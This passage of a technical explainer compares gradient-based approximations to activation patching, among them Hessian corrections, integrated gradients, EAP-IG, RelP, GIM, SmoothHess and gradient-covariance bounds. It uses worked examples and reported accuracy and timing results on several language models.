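Computing the scores separately for each component is slow, so Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that computes one product Hd for the changes to all components together and then reads off each component's share. But this share includes interactions with the other components. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing either component alone, but the shortcut adds 0.5 to each prediction and makes both wrong.

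Giving each component's change a random sign and averaging over many draws removes the interactions, but the estimates can be very noisy. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, examined the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the name task. For the median head, the standard deviation of an estimate from a single draw was 77 times the curvature being estimated. Reducing the noise to the size of the curvature would take about 6,000 draws, so computing 1,152 separate products would be quicker.

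### Averaging the slope along the path

Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the original and the replacement value, then multiplies the average by the change in value. It doesn't require second derivatives. For x₂ in the running example, the slope falls evenly from 2 to 0, so the average is 1 and the prediction is −2, which is correct.

Moving one component at a time requires a separate series of gradients for each component. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that one task would take 25 days on one graphics processor. The five-step Hessian correction also takes ten backward passes per head if we compute it separately for each head. In nine comparisons at ten passes per head, the correction was significantly more accurate than integrated gradients in two and not significantly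 different in seven.

A version called EAP-IG takes less compute because it changes all components together. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that it interpolates between the two prompts' embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and averages the gradients along the way. The number of passes then doesn't depend on the number of components, but the scores describe a joint change. On the straight path from (1, 1) to (0, 0), both slopes of x₁x₂ fall from 1 to 0, so each coordinate gets a score of −0.5. The two scores add up to the true joint effect of −1, but removing either coordinate alone also has an effect of −1.

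Most of a straight path can also lie in a flat region, where the sampled gradients are close to zero. *EAP-GP* (2025) proposes using the model's gradients to choose each step so that the path avoids such regions. This can help when many components change together, but it adds nothing for a single direction, because the component can then change along only one line.

### Changing the backward pass

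Other methods change how the backward pass treats particular operations. For example, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax. This would give the correct weight of 0.523 in the attention example without another run of the whole network, but it doesn't correct errors that arise elsewhere. In Zhang and Wang's own implementation, the method lowered the error in Pythia-410M from 4.4 to 2.9 percent for attention heads, but only from 35.2 to 33.8 percent for neurons. With the one-step Hessian correction, the error was 1.0 percent for heads and 11.7 percent for neurons.

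*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats several quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights and the length by which the network normalises the residual stream. It does the same with the gate in smooth activation functions. SiLU, for example, multiplies x by a gate σ(x) between 0 and 1. If x falls from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1.76, while the ordinary slope predicts a fall of 2.18. Holding the gate constant makes the prediction exact, but only if the replacement value is zero.

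RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as attribution patching does. For the outputs of the fully connected layers in GPT-2 Large, its correlation with activation patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Users also have to choose suitable rules for each type of model. Holding attention weights constant gives a score of zero to any component that matters only because it changes where a head attends.

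*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes GIM, a method that makes three changes to the backward pass. The first deals with redundant words. Suppose an attention head gives two words a weight of 0.5 each and both words supply the value 1. If we lower one word's attention score, its weight moves to the other word and the output stays at 1. The gradient is therefore zero for each score, although lowering both scores would change the output. GIM flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, so words with different values also get weight and the gradient is usually nonzero.

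Next, GIM halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In Edin and colleagues' example, the network multiplies a query of 4X by a key of 5X, which gives 180 at X = 3. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360, so halving it gives the right answer. If a component affects only the query, though, the original prediction is exact and halving the gradient makes it wrong.

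Finally, GIM treats the normalisation factor as fixed, as RelP does. For the vector (3, 1) from the previous section, this correctly predicts that removing the first coordinate lowers its normalised value by 0.949, whereas the ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 0.095. But it also predicts no change in the second coordinate's normalised value, which actually rises by 0.684.

### Why better circuits can come from worse predictions

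Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark that keeps the highest-scoring connections, replaces the rest with their values on another prompt and measures how much of the model's performance survives. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching. But when Zhang and Wang compared predictions for individual heads with the results of activation patching, GIM was significantly worse than the ordinary gradient in 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's name task, its error was 54.71 percent, three times that of the first-order prediction.

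Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. The benchmark replaces many connections together. An accurate single-component method scores two redundant components at zero, as shown earlier, so a circuit built from its scores omits both. GIM gives both a high score, which is correct for removing them together but wrong for removing either one alone.

Measuring the effect of each connection exactly doesn't guarantee a good circuit. The benchmark also includes exact activation patching, which patches one connection at a time. On multiple-choice questions with a small Qwen model, it scored 0.85, the same as ordinary attribution patching, while GIM scored 2.47.

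*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. RelP found better circuits in almost all settings, using one backward pass where integrated gradients used ten, and about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the performance. But the paper judged each circuit by ablating everything outside it, so the results don't show how well RelP predicts the effect of ablating one neuron.

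### Learning the errors from a few measurements

If the errors follow a pattern, a few real measurements can correct many predictions. Zhang and colleagues studied the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, where the predictions for a single prompt are often mostly too high or mostly too low. They used 64 measurements on a sample of neurons with predictions of all sizes, then added the median error to every unmeasured prediction. They used another 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest predictions.

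The average error was 17 to 26 percent lower than when the same computing time was used only to measure the largest predictions. The sample has to be representative, because estimating the shift from the neurons with the largest predictions raised the overall error in eight of nine settings. The method hardly affects a search for the most important neurons, because both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

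Prediction errors for a component can also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured 1,600 effects of attention heads on 50 prompts and used each head's average error to correct its predicted average effect on 100 new prompts. This cut the error by 75 to 79 percent in two models on a fact-completion task. On the name task, it raised the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52 percent, probably because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the predicted effect was large. Where the correction helps, they project that it saves as much computation as it requires after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

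### Curvature for ReLU networks

The reliability score can miss a large error in a network with ReLU units. In f(x) = x + max(1 − x, 0), the backup component max(1 − x, 0) is off at x = 2, so the curvature and the score are both zero there, even though the predicted change from removing x is twice the true change.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, estimate the curvature of a smoothed network instead. The smoothed output at x is the average of f(x + ε), where ε is normally distributed noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the smoothed function has

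gradient = E[∇f(x + ε)] and Hessian = E[ε ∇f(x + ε)ᵀ] / σ².

The second formula, a form of Stein's lemma, requires only ordinary gradients at noisy points. If the gradients tend to be larger where ε is positive, the function bends upward. When the input to the unit max(x, 0) falls from 1 to −2, its output falls by 1, but the plain slope predicts a fall of 3. With σ = 1, the smoothed slope is 0.84 and the smoothed curvature is 0.24, so the second-order prediction is a fall of 1.44.

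Torop and colleagues used this to predict the outputs of image classifiers near a given image. On CIFAR-10, for changes of length up to 1, the mean squared error was 5.0 with the plain gradient, 0.49 with the smoothed gradient, and 0.12 with the smoothed gradient and smoothed Hessian together. The combination did best in all 18 comparisons across three sets of images. But the noise must suit the length of the change, and a second-order approximation can still fail over longer distances. In their largest attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier, the smoothed gradient alone worked better than the combination.

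The full Hessian is impractical to store for large inputs because its size grows with the square of the number of coordinates. But to test one direction v, we need only the average of (v·ε)(v·∇f(x + ε))/σ², which is a single number.

### Gradient covariance along the path

We can take the gradients for G along the ablation path too. What follows is a derivation and not a method with experimental support. Under mean ablation, x moves to x − av, where a = v·(x − μ). The exact change is −a times the average slope along this path. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

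mean squared change ≤ vᵀ E[a² ∫ ∇f(x − sav) ∇f(x − sav)ᵀ ds] v, with s running from 0 to 1.

The expression between the two v's is a gradient covariance that includes gradients from the whole path and weights them by the squared distance. Unlike the Poincaré bound, this bound applies to mean ablation and makes no assumption about the data distribution. For x₂ in the running example, the bound is 1, the true mean squared change is 0.75, and the first-order prediction at each point gives 3.

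The difference is much greater for f(x) = tanh(5x) with tight clusters of data at −3 and +3. G is practically zero there, although moving x to its mean changes the output by 1. The path-averaged bound is 10, which is too large but detects the change. For a closer estimate, we can average the gradients before squaring, as integrated gradients does. With ten evenly spaced gradients between 3 and 0, the estimated change is 0.96.

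The path depends on v, so every direction needs its own matrix, and we can no longer find the most important directions by computing eigenvectors once. A shared path from x straight to μ gives one matrix for all directions, but it can miss the effect of removing one component alone. For example, let f(x) = max(|x₁ − x₂| − 1, 0), with data close to the line x₁ = x₂ and a mean of zero. The function is flat along the shared path, but setting only x₁ to zero from (3, 3) raises the output from 0 to 2.

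Adding noise to the data before computing the gradients also gives a single matrix:

G_σ = E[∇f(x + ε) ∇f(x + ε)ᵀ].

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ has the Poincaré constant σ². The mean squared change in the output from redrawing the noise along v is therefore at most 2σ²vᵀG_σv, even if the data form separate clusters. In the tanh example with σ = 1, G_σ is about 0.03, so the steep region now shows up in G_σ. But only about 2 in 1,000 noisy points fall within 0.2 of zero, where the function is steep, so a small sample could easily miss that region. The bound also covers only the response to the noise, and an ablation may move x much farther than the noise does.

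Averaging the gradients over the noise at each data point before taking the outer product gives the gradient covariance of the smoothed network, in which rapid oscillations cancel. For f(x) = sin(x₁) + 0.1 sin(100x₂), the diagonal entries of G are 0.57 and 50, although redrawing x₁ changes f far more than redrawing x₂ does. With σ = 0.1, the entries for the smoothed function are 0.56 and practically zero, which correctly ranks x₁ above x₂.

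### When is it cheaper to run the ablation?

For a short list of candidate ablations, running each one is usually faster and more accurate than estimating its effect with a one-step Hessian correction. Measuring the effect of one ablation on one input takes a forward pass through the layers after the ablation. Hessian corrections on the same input can share a forward pass and the first backward pass, but each candidate needs its own second backward pass, which usually takes longer than a forward pass and still gives an approximate result.

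Zhang and colleagues timed the alternatives on Gemma-2-9B's name task. Here the error is the sum of absolute errors over all 14,336 neurons in a layer, divided by the sum of absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order prediction only | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Measuring the neurons with the largest predictions | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Shared correction with 256 measurements | 0.95% | 2.7 |
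| One-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, four points | 1.31% | 73.8 |
| Five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Measuring every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336. On the other two tasks, measuring every neuron took 53 and 69 seconds, while the five-step correction took about 169. These times depend on the hardware and on how many ablations can run in parallel, but the gap is wide.

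Gradients save time when one backward pass covers thousands of candidates, as in the first row of the table. They are also useful when there is no list of candidates, because G can narrow the infinitely many directions in a residual stream down to a few. Ablating ten such directions separately on 200 inputs takes 2,200 forward passes, including 200 without ablation. One-step corrections would take 200 forward passes and 2,200 backward passes, which are slower.
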